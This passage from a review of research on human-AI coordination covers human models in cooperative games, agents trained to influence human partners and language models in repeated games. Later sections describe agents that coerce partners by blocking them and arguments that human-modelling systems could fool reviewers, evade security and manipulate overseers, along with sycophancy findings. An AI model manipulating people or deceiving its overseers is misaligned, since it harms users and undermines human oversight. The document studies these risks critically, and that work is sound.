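| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.9 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |

Some of the resemblance is built in, since the researchers set a minimum press length and a pause between actions. The last two rows show that people still wait longer than the limited partners before correcting a tilt, and more often do nothing at all. The partners may correct faster partly because they still receive the craft's exact rate of rotation, from which they could work out tilts they are not supposed to notice. People's scores also varied about four times as much as the limited partners' scores.

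### Results with unfamiliar partners

Simmons and colleagues compared their agent with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, by population-based training and by joint training, in which the two players learn together from scratch. They trained ten agents of each type and tested them across 96,000 games in total, with partners the agents had not played with before.

| Training method | New partners of the kind used in training | Partners of the other three kinds | Change |
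|---|---|---|---|
| Partners with human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the agents trained with limited partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with familiar ones. But limited partners are the hardest for every agent to work with, so testing agents with unfamiliar kinds of partner favors those that trained with limited ones. Going by the published averages, leaving limited partners out of the last comparison shrinks the drop for population-based training from 35 points to about 10, and the drop for Fictitious Co-Play from 48 to about 22.

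A fairer comparison uses only partners of kinds that neither agent trained with. With these partners, the new agents were 4.5 points behind population-based training and 4.0 ahead of Fictitious Co-Play, but neither difference was significant. They beat joint training by 27.5 points.

With limited partners, the new agents scored about 21 points more than Fictitious Co-Play, though they had the advantage of training with that kind of partner. They did not clearly outscore population-based training, so the benefit over the best existing method may be small even if people closely resemble the limited partners.

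None of these agents had played with people when the paper appeared in October 2026. The researchers had planned a study in which 100 people would each play alone and with all four types of agent. The study would also test whether rankings from cross-play hold with human partners.

### Slowing an agent to human speed

Researchers can also impose human timing on the agent itself without changing its policy. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, took one Overcooked agent trained by self-play and tested it with people at two speeds. In the first study, the agent made a decision on every frame. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals sampled from games played by two people.

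The researchers measured complementarity, which here means that a human-AI team does better than both a pair of people and a pair of AI agents. They calculated

score of human-AI teams / max(score of human pairs, score of AI pairs)

The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slow one; a value above 1 would show complementarity. In both studies, human-AI teams scored significantly lower than human pairs and AI pairs.

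The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 exaggerates how much the human-AI teams improved, because slowing the agent also lowered the scores of the AI pairs in the denominator. In an invented example, if two fast agents deliver 50 soups and two slow agents or two people deliver 10, a ratio of 0.13 means 6.5 soups and a ratio of 0.75 means 7.5. The ratio rises almost sixfold, but the human-AI team delivers only one more soup. In the actual results, AI pairs at the slower speed scored about the same as human pairs.

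With the fast agent, people did more of every kind of task than the agent did. With the slow agent, roles were more distinct, with the agent concentrating on putting onions in pots and people doing more of the plating. A measure of how evenly the two shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39 (*p* < .001).

Human timing may not have caused these changes, even though the policy was the same at both speeds. The researchers recruited the two groups for separate studies and do not report assigning people to a speed at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also excluded 10% of the participants in the first study and 22% in the second. They excluded 45% of the human pairs, which served as the baseline for both studies, probably in part because one inactive player disqualifies a pair. The remaining pairs may therefore have been unusually diligent.

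The fast agent may also have failed simply because it had trained only with a partner as fast as itself and was not used to one who acts much less often, as a person does. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training agents with partners of many speeds. If that worked, the agent could work with slower people without having to slow down.

### Learning from remembered outcomes

People also change their play as they gain experience, which neither a clone of recorded games nor a partner with fixed reaction times does. Instance-based learning is a psychological theory of how they do this. Each experience leaves a memory of the situation, the action and its outcome, and a person values an option by blending the outcomes they remember:

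*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is a remembered outcome and *P*ᵢ is its weight. The weight depends on the memory's activation *A*ᵢ, which is higher for memories that are recent, frequent or similar to the current situation:

*P*ᵢ = exp(*A*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*A*ⱼ/τ)

The number τ, unrelated to the anchor policy above, sets how strongly the most active memories dominate. If an experience happened once, *t* rounds ago, in the same situation, its activation is −*d* log *t* plus random noise, where *d* sets how fast memories fade.

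Suppose a choice earned 40 points four rounds ago and 20 points in the last round. With the standard values *d* = 0.5 and τ ≈ 0.35, the older memory has a weight of 0.12 and the newer one 0.88. The person values the choice at about 22.5, below the unweighted average of 30. One recent disappointment can therefore make someone avoid a good option, and the model predicts when they will return to it.

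Researchers also use the theory to model other kinds of human decisions. *CoAX* (2026) models how people interpret explanations of an AI system's decisions, by having a simulated user retrieve similar and recent examples from memory.

### Reasoning about a partner's reasoning

Predicting what a partner has learned is useful only if the agent uses the prediction to choose its actions. Level-k reasoning describes how many steps a player reasons about other players in this way. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on.

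Hu, Lerer and colleagues had tried this method in Hanabi, where it coordinated poorly. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) traced the failure to the order of training. The usual procedure finishes training one level before starting the next, so each level learns the quirks of a fixed partner. A level-5 agent trained this way averaged 22.77 points with its level-4 training partner, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other training runs.

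They instead trained all five levels at the same time. Each agent's partner then kept changing, so learning the partner's quirks no longer helped. Another version added an agent that learned a best response to all the levels together.

| Method | With separately trained agents | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|
| Levels trained one after another | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Levels trained together | 22.14 | 15.86 |
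| Levels trained together, plus a best response | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 |

The results are good for a method that uses no human data, but they are weak evidence that human-like reasoning helps. Much of the improvement came from the variety of practising with changing partners. Starting from a random player also helps because its hints carry no hidden meaning, so the level above it has to rely on what hints literally reveal. Cui and colleagues did not test their agents with people, and scores with a clone can be a poor guide to scores with people. Other-Play, the method that discourages arbitrary conventions, had scored almost twice as much with board game club members as it did with the clone, although the agents and the scoring may have differed.

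### An experiment with a medic and a firefighter

Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, combined level-k reasoning with instance-based learning and tested the result with people. In their game, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, without talking, and try to rescue as many victims as possible. The number of people the medic can rescue is

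70 − 5 × fire − 0.1 × distance when alone

70 − fire − 0.1 × distance when the firefighter is in the same room

The firefighter can rescue 40 − fire − 0.05 × distance people. If both rooms have a fire of 8 and are 100 away, the players can rescue 20 + 27 = 47 people separately, or 52 + 27 = 79 together. But if each room holds only 40 people, together they can save at most 40, so they should split up. Players do not know these formulas and have to learn from the results.

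A level-1 agent learns which rooms tend to give good rewards and ignores its partner. A level-2 agent uses a level-1 model to predict its partner's choice, then picks the room that goes best with that choice. After each round, it updates the model with the partner's actual choice.

In simulations, a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent did best, especially when the players needed to split up. Two agents of the same level did badly in those rounds, perhaps because both headed for the same attractive room or both avoided it, expecting the other to go there. The researchers therefore predicted that people reasoning at level 1 would do better with a level-2 agent than with a level-1 agent.

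The study recruited 240 people and kept 194 after attention checks. Each played 90 rounds with one type of partner. The game hid what their partner had chosen, to keep people at level 1. The table gives the average result on a scale from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 1 (the best).

| Partner | Average result |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 |
| Level 1 | 0.65 |
| Level 2 | 0.64 |
| Optimal | 0.86 |

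The level-2 agent had no advantage (*p* = .246), so the experiment did not support the prediction. The optimal partner's score shows that a better partner could have helped a great deal.

Seow and colleagues found a likely reason. The level-2 agent's model of its partner matched at most 65% of people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Once they adjusted the model's settings to each person, including how fast memories fade and how much each feature of a room counts, the model matched 80% by the fifth of 30 blocks.

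They then simulated the game again with people's recorded choices. In rounds where the players had to split up, the level-2 agent with the adjusted model gradually pulled ahead of the one with standard settings. This supports the idea that the original agent failed because it predicted people badly. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same choices it then predicted, and recorded choices don't show how people would have responded to a different partner. An agent playing with live people would have to learn each person's settings during the game.

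Two other features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. Some people may have reasoned about their partner even though they could not see its choices, which would put them above level 1. The bonus depended only on rounds in which one room was best whatever the partner did, so people had no financial reason to coordinate.

### Judging similarity as people do

Researchers have also tried to give AI systems a human sense of which things are alike. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines "representational alignment" as the agreement between two learners' internal descriptions of the world. Alignment with people could help an agent learn what they want. For example, if someone objects when a robot steals candy, the robot should also avoid stealing money, but it can infer this only if it treats the two acts as similar.

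*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared how people and 20 language models judged the similarity of 50 described actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. Some people rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, while others rated how similar each pair of actions was. The study measured each model's alignment as the correlation between its similarity scores and people's, and the highest was 0.40.

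For each language model, they built a simple agent that used the model's similarity scores to estimate the rating of an action:

*f*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) is the similarity between the new action *x* and an action *x*ᵢ the agent has tried, and the agent learns the numbers αᵢ from feedback. The agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received a score close to the human rating after each one. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

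Agents with more human-like similarity scores generally chose better-rated actions. For morality, the correlation between alignment with human similarity scores and average rating was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 with unfamiliar actions. While learning about morality, more aligned agents chose slightly more actions rated below 50, but Wynn and colleagues found that most of these were borderline and that the agents chose fewer seriously bad actions. Alignment did not help agents predict how difficult unfamiliar actions were, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person.

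Two further tests count against the explanation that the best-aligned models are simply better models in general. When the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarity scores towards the human ones, its agent improved. They also built an agent that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions. With unfamiliar actions, it chose immoral ones 438 times in 1,000, compared with 18 for an agent that used human similarity ratings. The length-based agent did better during learning when the goal was to choose long descriptions, so human-like similarity is not useful for every task.

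The evidence that alignment reduces the number of examples an agent needs is weaker. It comes from simulations in which the researchers calculated similarity scores from the moral scores the agent had to learn, then corrupted the similarity scores by varying amounts. Accurate similarity scores therefore already contained much of the information the agent had to learn. In the tests with human ratings, every agent got the same 1,000 rounds of feedback, so those tests show how well agents learned, not how many examples they needed.

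The benefit was also much smaller for nine chatbots that chose actions directly. The correlation between alignment and their average rating was only 0.1 (*p* = .013), apparently because nearly all of them already avoided immoral actions. The human ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and averaging them removed the disagreements that an assistant for one person would need to learn. The agents chose from a list and had no partner, so the study does not test whether human-like similarity judgements make an AI system a better teammate.

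## Predicting how people respond to the AI, and the risk of steering them

Most of the human models described so far predict what a person will do in a given situation. They leave out how people watch the AI, guess what it is trying to do and adjust their own actions. In Carroll and colleagues' study, for example, players learned to keep out of a self-play agent's way. An agent that predicts such reactions can choose moves that show a partner its plan or change what the partner does.

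### How people guess an AI's goal

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* in which a person and an AI must put out a fire. They need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, and each can get only one. They cannot talk, but they can see each other move. The person is closer to the hydrant than to the extinguisher. An AI that expects the person to go to the hydrant whatever the AI does will take the long route to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the AI can head for the hydrant, and the person will go for the extinguisher.

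Suppose the hydrant is two steps from the person and three from the AI, and the extinguisher is four steps from the person and nine from the AI. The first plan takes nine steps. The second takes four, or slightly more if the person starts off in the wrong direction.

To use the second plan, the AI has to predict what the person will infer from its moves. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues began with a clone of human players that predicts how someone with a known goal will move. They then assumed that people expect the AI to move in the same way and update their beliefs about its goal accordingly:

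*B*(*g*) ∝ *P*(*g*) · Π π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *g*)

Here *P*(*g*) is how likely the person thought goal *g* was at the start, and *B*(*g*) is how likely they think it is now. The product covers all the AI's moves so far, and π is the probability the clone gives each move if the goal is *g*. A step that is four times as likely if the AI is going to the hydrant as if it isn't multiplies the person's odds on the hydrant by four, just as each tomato choice raised an agent's odds that its partner was a tomato-lover.

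Real people are less consistent than this. When 200 people watched an agent move through a small grid and said which of two goals it was heading for, they were right only 59% of the time. The belief model matched 58% of their guesses, compared with 50% for a version that assumed people expect perfect moves. Its cross-entropy loss was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always giving both goals an equal chance. The model therefore predicts an individual's guesses poorly.

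It was more useful for making an agent's goal easier to read. The researchers gave an agent a bonus for moves from which the belief model could infer the right goal. They then showed 300 people short sequences of moves from four kinds of agent. People identified the goals of agents trained without the bonus only 55% to 60% of the time. They did significantly better with agents trained with it, and best when the belief model was based on real human moves.

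### An agent that plans around people's guesses

The main experiment used an eight-by-eight grid. Each player could go to a star or a triangle, and the team scored only if both players reached the same shape without colliding. The researchers trained one agent with the clone, which ignores what the agent does. They trained another with a version of the clone that guesses the agent's goal and acts on the guess. The table shows average scores with simulated partners in 10,000 grids.

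| Simulated partner | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | Trained with the clone | Trained with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clone | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Clone that guesses the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief model helps a great deal when the partner watches the agent, and hurts slightly when the partner doesn't. To find out which kind of partner people are, the researchers randomly assigned 400 people to the five agents for 30 games each. The agent trained with the belief model scored highest, well ahead of the one trained with the plain clone (*p* < .0001). Both agents relied on the same human data, so the difference very likely comes from modelling people's guesses. A study with 300 people in a simpler game gave the same result.

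In one grid, the agent immediately moved up to show that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people went for the star too. The self-play agent moved down, which did not make its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same shape. In another grid, most of the agents waited for the person to commit first, and the belief model gave no advantage.

This game suits the method because almost everything in it depends on guessing the partner's goal. The belief model also stays the same throughout, whereas people may get better at interpreting an agent's behavior as they get used to it.

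### Showing people the agent's next moves

A designer can also make an agent's plans clearer without changing the agent. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to predict an Overcooked agent's next three actions and displayed the predictions on the player's screen as arrows and icons. The predictor learned from recordings of the agent playing with itself and with other agents of varying skill. It needs no human data or access to the agent's inner workings, so someone other than the agent's developer could build it.

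The researchers tested it with 87 people in five kitchens. One group saw the predictions, another saw random ones and a third saw none. Everyone played with both a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. The real predictions significantly raised scores in four kitchens, while the random ones brought no improvement. In the fifth kitchen, one cook naturally fills the pots while the other serves, so they rarely get in each other's way and the predictions had little room to raise scores.

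People who saw the real predictions also said they could better tell what their partner was going to do, even though the predictions were sometimes wrong. In games with people, the predictions were right for 60% to 82% of the self-play agent's actions, depending on the kitchen, and for 77% to 87% of the other agent's.

The predictions were most useful when the agent had two sensible routes and the person needed to know which one to leave free. The person still decides what to do with this information, but Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with a predictor to mislead the people who rely on it.

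### Learning to influence a partner

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to change what their partners do. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error, so it needs no practice with people or with a model of them. The agent estimates the expected total reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) by repeatedly moving each estimate towards

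*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is what the agent would do next, and γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less.

This rule lets the agent combine pieces of different games. In one recording, a cook may put a plate on a counter. In another, a cook may notice a plate nearby, pick it up and serve a soup. Suppose a plate next to the partner led to a delivery worth 40 points half the time. Having a plate there is then worth about 20 points, and so is putting one there, even if nobody in the recordings ever passed a plate on purpose.

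The estimates can be badly wrong for actions that nobody took. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

α [log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*ᵣ)]

The sum covers all possible actions, *a*ᵣ is the action in the recording, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there are two actions. If the recorded one has a value of 2 and the other has an estimated value of 10, the part in brackets is about 8. It falls to 0.7 if the estimate for the other action drops to 2. The agent therefore favours actions it has evidence for.

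In the first experiment, the agent knew a bonus rule that its partner did not. Soups earned double if the person delivered them in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, or if they contained only tomatoes in the Forced Coordination kitchen. The researchers had recorded 20 ordinary games between people in each kitchen, and added five in which one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to counters. They recalculated the rewards in all these games under the new rules and trained the agent on the resulting data.

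Ten people then played with the new agent, with a clone trained on all the recordings, and with a clone trained on the ten best games. Each agent played 30 games per kitchen. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, the new agent averaged 220 points in the delivery task, about 50% more than the best alternative, and 165 in the tomato task, about twice as much.

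In one game, the agent put a plate on the counter near the person and went to fetch ingredients. The person dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup.

A second experiment gave the agent an estimate of its partner's strategy. A neural network reduced the last few situations to eight numbers that it could use to predict the partner's next action, and the agent used these numbers to choose its own action. Tomato soup again earned double. This time the recordings included attempts at influence, because one player in each pair knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information.

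With the same ten people, this agent scored higher than both an agent that saw only the current situation and one with a plain memory of recent events. It learned to stand in its partner's way when the partner headed for the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

The scores are good evidence that the agent learned more than it could have by imitation. The evidence that it did so by changing people's behaviour is weaker, since it comes mainly from example games. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a robotics researcher who was not involved, told Science News that the paper should have documented the changes in people's behaviour more fully. The partners' main weakness was also artificial. They cooked onions because nobody had told them about the bonus, and a one-line message would have solved the problem.

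### Influence that wears off

People may also stop responding to an agent's influence. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated car with a fixed model of how drivers react. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver down, and its model predicted that drivers would give way if it pulled in front of them.

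Each participant met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five took part online and chose whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The car's influence faded in both groups. By the end, the online participants passed it more often than at the start, and the drivers got further along the road (*p* < .001 for each). The drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so their progress was probably not just due to better driving. The online participants showed no significant change only at the roundabout, perhaps because they rarely gave way there to begin with.

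Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that also model how people's reactions change over time. In studies with 11 and 20 people, these robots maintained their influence across more than 25 encounters better than robots using earlier methods did. People can evidently learn to resist an agent with a crude model of them, but they may not be able to resist one with a better model.

### From helping to manipulating

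A model that is good enough to help a person is also good enough to manipulate them, because both depend on the same predictions. Let *P*(*b* | *a*) be the probability that a person responds to the agent's action *a* by doing *b*. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) · *R*(*a*, *b*)

A designer can replace the reward *R* without changing *P*. An agent that predicts people will cook tomatoes if it blocks the onions can use that prediction to earn points for the team, but a shop could use it to sell more tomatoes. Both count as influence under Sagheb and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a robot change someone's behaviour and earn more reward as a result, whether or not the person benefits, and in the driving experiment the person was supposed to lose.

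Hong, Levine and Dragan acknowledge this problem. They expect agents to act as coaches for people who lack information, but warn that an agent with a wrong idea of what people want will steer them towards worse results. Their example is recommender systems, which can waste people's time and increase polarisation.

Even if the agent has the right goal, its methods may be unacceptable. The agent that blocked the onions shared its reward with its partner, so both gained from the extra points. But Micah Carroll, who led the original Overcooked study, told Science News that blocking someone's path could still be a form of coercion. A plate on the counter is easier to accept because the person can ignore it. Carroll would like people to be able to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. For example, they might let it argue for a strategy but not force them to follow it.

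### The case for avoiding human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, suggest that researchers put more effort into AI systems that model people little or not at all. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle most intellectual tasks), and their "human models" include models of both what people approve of and how people behave.

Their main argument is that human models make an AI system's work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a public transport network and the plans look good to reviewers. If the system models transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what reviewers like, it may have found a bad design that appeals to them.

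A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they mistakenly approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of the reviewers raises that 10% to 60%, the chance that an approved design is good falls to 60%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. As the student gets better at passing exams, the marks become a worse measure of what the student knows.

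Avoiding human models would not completely remove this problem. Developers who keep adjusting a system until they like its designs may accidentally end up with one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people review a design, not throughout the system's own search.

The argument is most convincing when people can judge a result only by how it looks. It is less convincing in Overcooked, where the game counts delivered soups, so an AI cannot use knowledge of human taste to get credit for soups that haven't been delivered.

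They also argue that mistakes in building a system would do more harm if the system knew a lot about people. A programmer might accidentally reverse the sign of a goal, so that the system pursues the opposite of what was intended. This would be bad if the goal were solving puzzles, but far worse if it were satisfying human preferences. A faulty system with a good model of human psychology would also be better at hiding what it does, getting past security and manipulating the people in charge. And if a system cares about what people value, outsiders could try to control it by threatening those things.

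Kumar and Garrabrant's last two arguments are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, so running it could be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this second risk only slightly.

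A further argument is that manipulation is much harder to detect in an assistant than in a system that designs engines. The engine designer has little need to reason about human psychology, so a monitor could treat any sign of such reasoning as a warning. An assistant has to reason about people all the time, so a monitor would have to separate helpful reasoning from manipulative reasoning.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their case decisive. They admit that it is hard to define a useful task without referring to what people want, and that even a transport problem or a puzzle reveals something about the people who set it. Copying aspects of human thinking may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

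### Replies to the case

One reply is that an agent with no model of people can also harm or influence them. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's tests, cars trained by self-play alone hit recorded human drivers nearly twice as often as cars trained to stay close to human driving. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent had no model of people, but people still adapted to it.

Another is that the most capable AI systems already model people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they learn a lot about how people argue, feel and decide. Developers could still avoid human models in specialised systems, such as those that design materials, but not in a general chatbot.

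Leaving out human data may not be enough to keep a system from learning about people either. Zhang and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent without any, yet its internal state contained information about its partner's skill. Systems also learn how people think from human oversight, when people give feedback on how a system reached its answer and not just on the answer. Preventing this would mean giving up some of that oversight.

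A third reply is to keep using human models but try to limit the agent's influence through its reward. Sagheb and colleagues' car slowed people down because its designers rewarded it for doing so. A reward for both cars' progress would have given it less reason to use that tactic. Hong, Levine and Dragan also want agents to be properly uncertain, like robots in assistance games, which are uncertain about what a person wants. An agent that is unsure whether its partner would welcome being influenced has a reason to hold back.

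This precaution is sensible, but the onion-blocking agent shows its limits. Rewarding soups does not rule out coercion, so designers would have to add a penalty for each tactic that people object to. Rewarding the system for users' approval carries a different risk, because the system may win that approval by misleading or flattering them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines this problem in language models trained on user feedback.

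### Evidence from chatbots

Experiments from 2026 had mixed results on how much chatbots change what people do and want. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a study with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how they split the money.

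The decision involved real money, so the result is more convincing than a survey would be. But it concerns a single conversation with a general chatbot. Joey Hong has suggested that offline reinforcement learning might teach a system to get people to give more to charity, and a system trained for that purpose could have a larger effect.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that longer use did change people's preferences. Researchers assigned participants to talk to an AI for 28 days about personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked, then asked with whom they would prefer to discuss personal issues. The odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (odds ratio 3.03). For example, if 20% of the non-personal group had chosen AI, about 43% of the personal group would have done so. The odds of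 choosing a human were lower in the personal group (odds ratio 0.56).

This shift shows that a month of conversations can change whom people want to confide in, even when someone else chose the topic. The shift is not necessarily manipulation, because some people may have found the conversations useful and reasonably wanted more.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a clearer harm from AI that flatters its users and readily agrees with them. In experiments that included a three-week study with 12 sessions, such AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time. A chatbot's developer could easily miss this effect, because users' ratings of a conversation do not measure effects on their friendships.

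## Language models as partners and as stand-ins for people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by learning from human writing, unlike the agents in Overcooked and Hanabi. They learn to predict the next word of a text, using the same kind of cross-entropy loss as behaviour cloning, so they imitate people before anyone trains them to cooperate.

Researchers call the result of this first stage a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and reward answers that people rate highly or that solve a problem correctly. Post-training changes how the model acts towards a partner. It also changes how well the model predicts people, which matters when developers use it in place of a human user.

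### Repeated games with a partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. All five are now several generations old. The models played two-player games of ten rounds, choosing between two options in each round, and received the rules and the results of earlier rounds as text. The researchers ran 1,224 games and divided each model's score by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour.

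GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.99 in games where one outcome is best for both players, and 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, where each player gains by betraying the other. It scored lower, 0.80, in "biased" games, many of which require players to coordinate even though they prefer different outcomes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that the researchers examined most closely, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 started by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. Under standard game theory, players should defect when both know which round is the last, so this counts as strong play. But two players who cooperate throughout earn 80 points each, compared with 50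 each for two who always defect. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

The coordination game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which one player prefers football and the other prefers ballet. Each player gets 10 points if both go to that player's favourite event, 7 if both go to the other one, and nothing if they go separately. People often solve this by taking turns. When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that took turns, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. They therefore chose the same event in only half the rounds, and GPT-4 scored 50 points to the program's 35. Perfect turn-taking would have given each of them 85.

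When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it watched the same game as an outsider. But it did not use these predictions to choose its own moves. The researchers therefore told it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a technique they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 then took turns from the fifth round, and the share of matching rounds rose from 50% to 80%.

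Predicting first also helped GPT-4 when it played with people. In an experiment, 195 participants played ten rounds of each game with either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first, without knowing whether their partner was a person. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played with the predicting version matched their partner more often and scored more points (*p* < .001 for each). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly (*p* = .01), but people's scores did not change significantly. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

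Nobody appears to have repeated the coordination test with 2026 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, still relies on the GPT-4 result. It also describes 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave more readily than people, so GPT-4's harshness was not typical even among models of its time. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews many such studies and concludes that language models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game-theoretic solutions than people.

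The evidence on newer models comes from a competitive game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people at repeated rock-paper-scissors because they detected patterns in their opponent's play much earlier. Better prediction alone would not have fixed GPT-4's play, since it predicted its partner's moves correctly but did not act on the predictions. But many newer models reason step by step before they answer, and some may now do without prompting what the researchers had to prompt GPT-4 to do.

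### How post-training changes the imitation

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers. They used 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in the two games from Akata and colleagues' experiment. For each decision, they gave the model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice.

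The base model's predictions correlated more closely with people's choices than the post-trained model's did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In the two games from Akata and colleagues, base models did better in 81 comparisons and post-trained models in 13. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not change this pattern.

The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models in single-round games, and about twice as often when people chose between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues explain this as a bias towards behaviour that people approve of. Such behaviour is a reasonable guess about a stranger's first move, but as a game goes on, people retaliate, return favours and adjust to earlier rounds.

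*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how much post-training worsens models' predictions of human behavior. It uses transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measures how much probability each model gave to every response. Models post-trained to follow instructions predicted people worse than their base models by 0.11 standard deviations, and models post-trained for reasoning by 0.14. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family of open models, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving.

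Giving the models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers had almost no effect on how well they predicted that person. A short description of a user may therefore not be enough to turn a language model into a model of that user.

The two studies disagree about simple choices, since the larger one found that post-training hurt predictions in every type of experiment. Their measures may explain part of the difference. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which is higher when a model ranks choices correctly. The other study scored the probability of each individual response, and that score also drops when a model is too sure. But post-training also made the models' most likely answers less accurate, so overconfidence is not the whole explanation.

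The repeated-game result is awkward for cooperative assistants because people talk to the post-trained version, which predicts human behavior less well than the base model once an interaction has a history. A developer could use the base model to predict what the person will do and the post-trained version to choose the assistant's actions, but these studies did not try that.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

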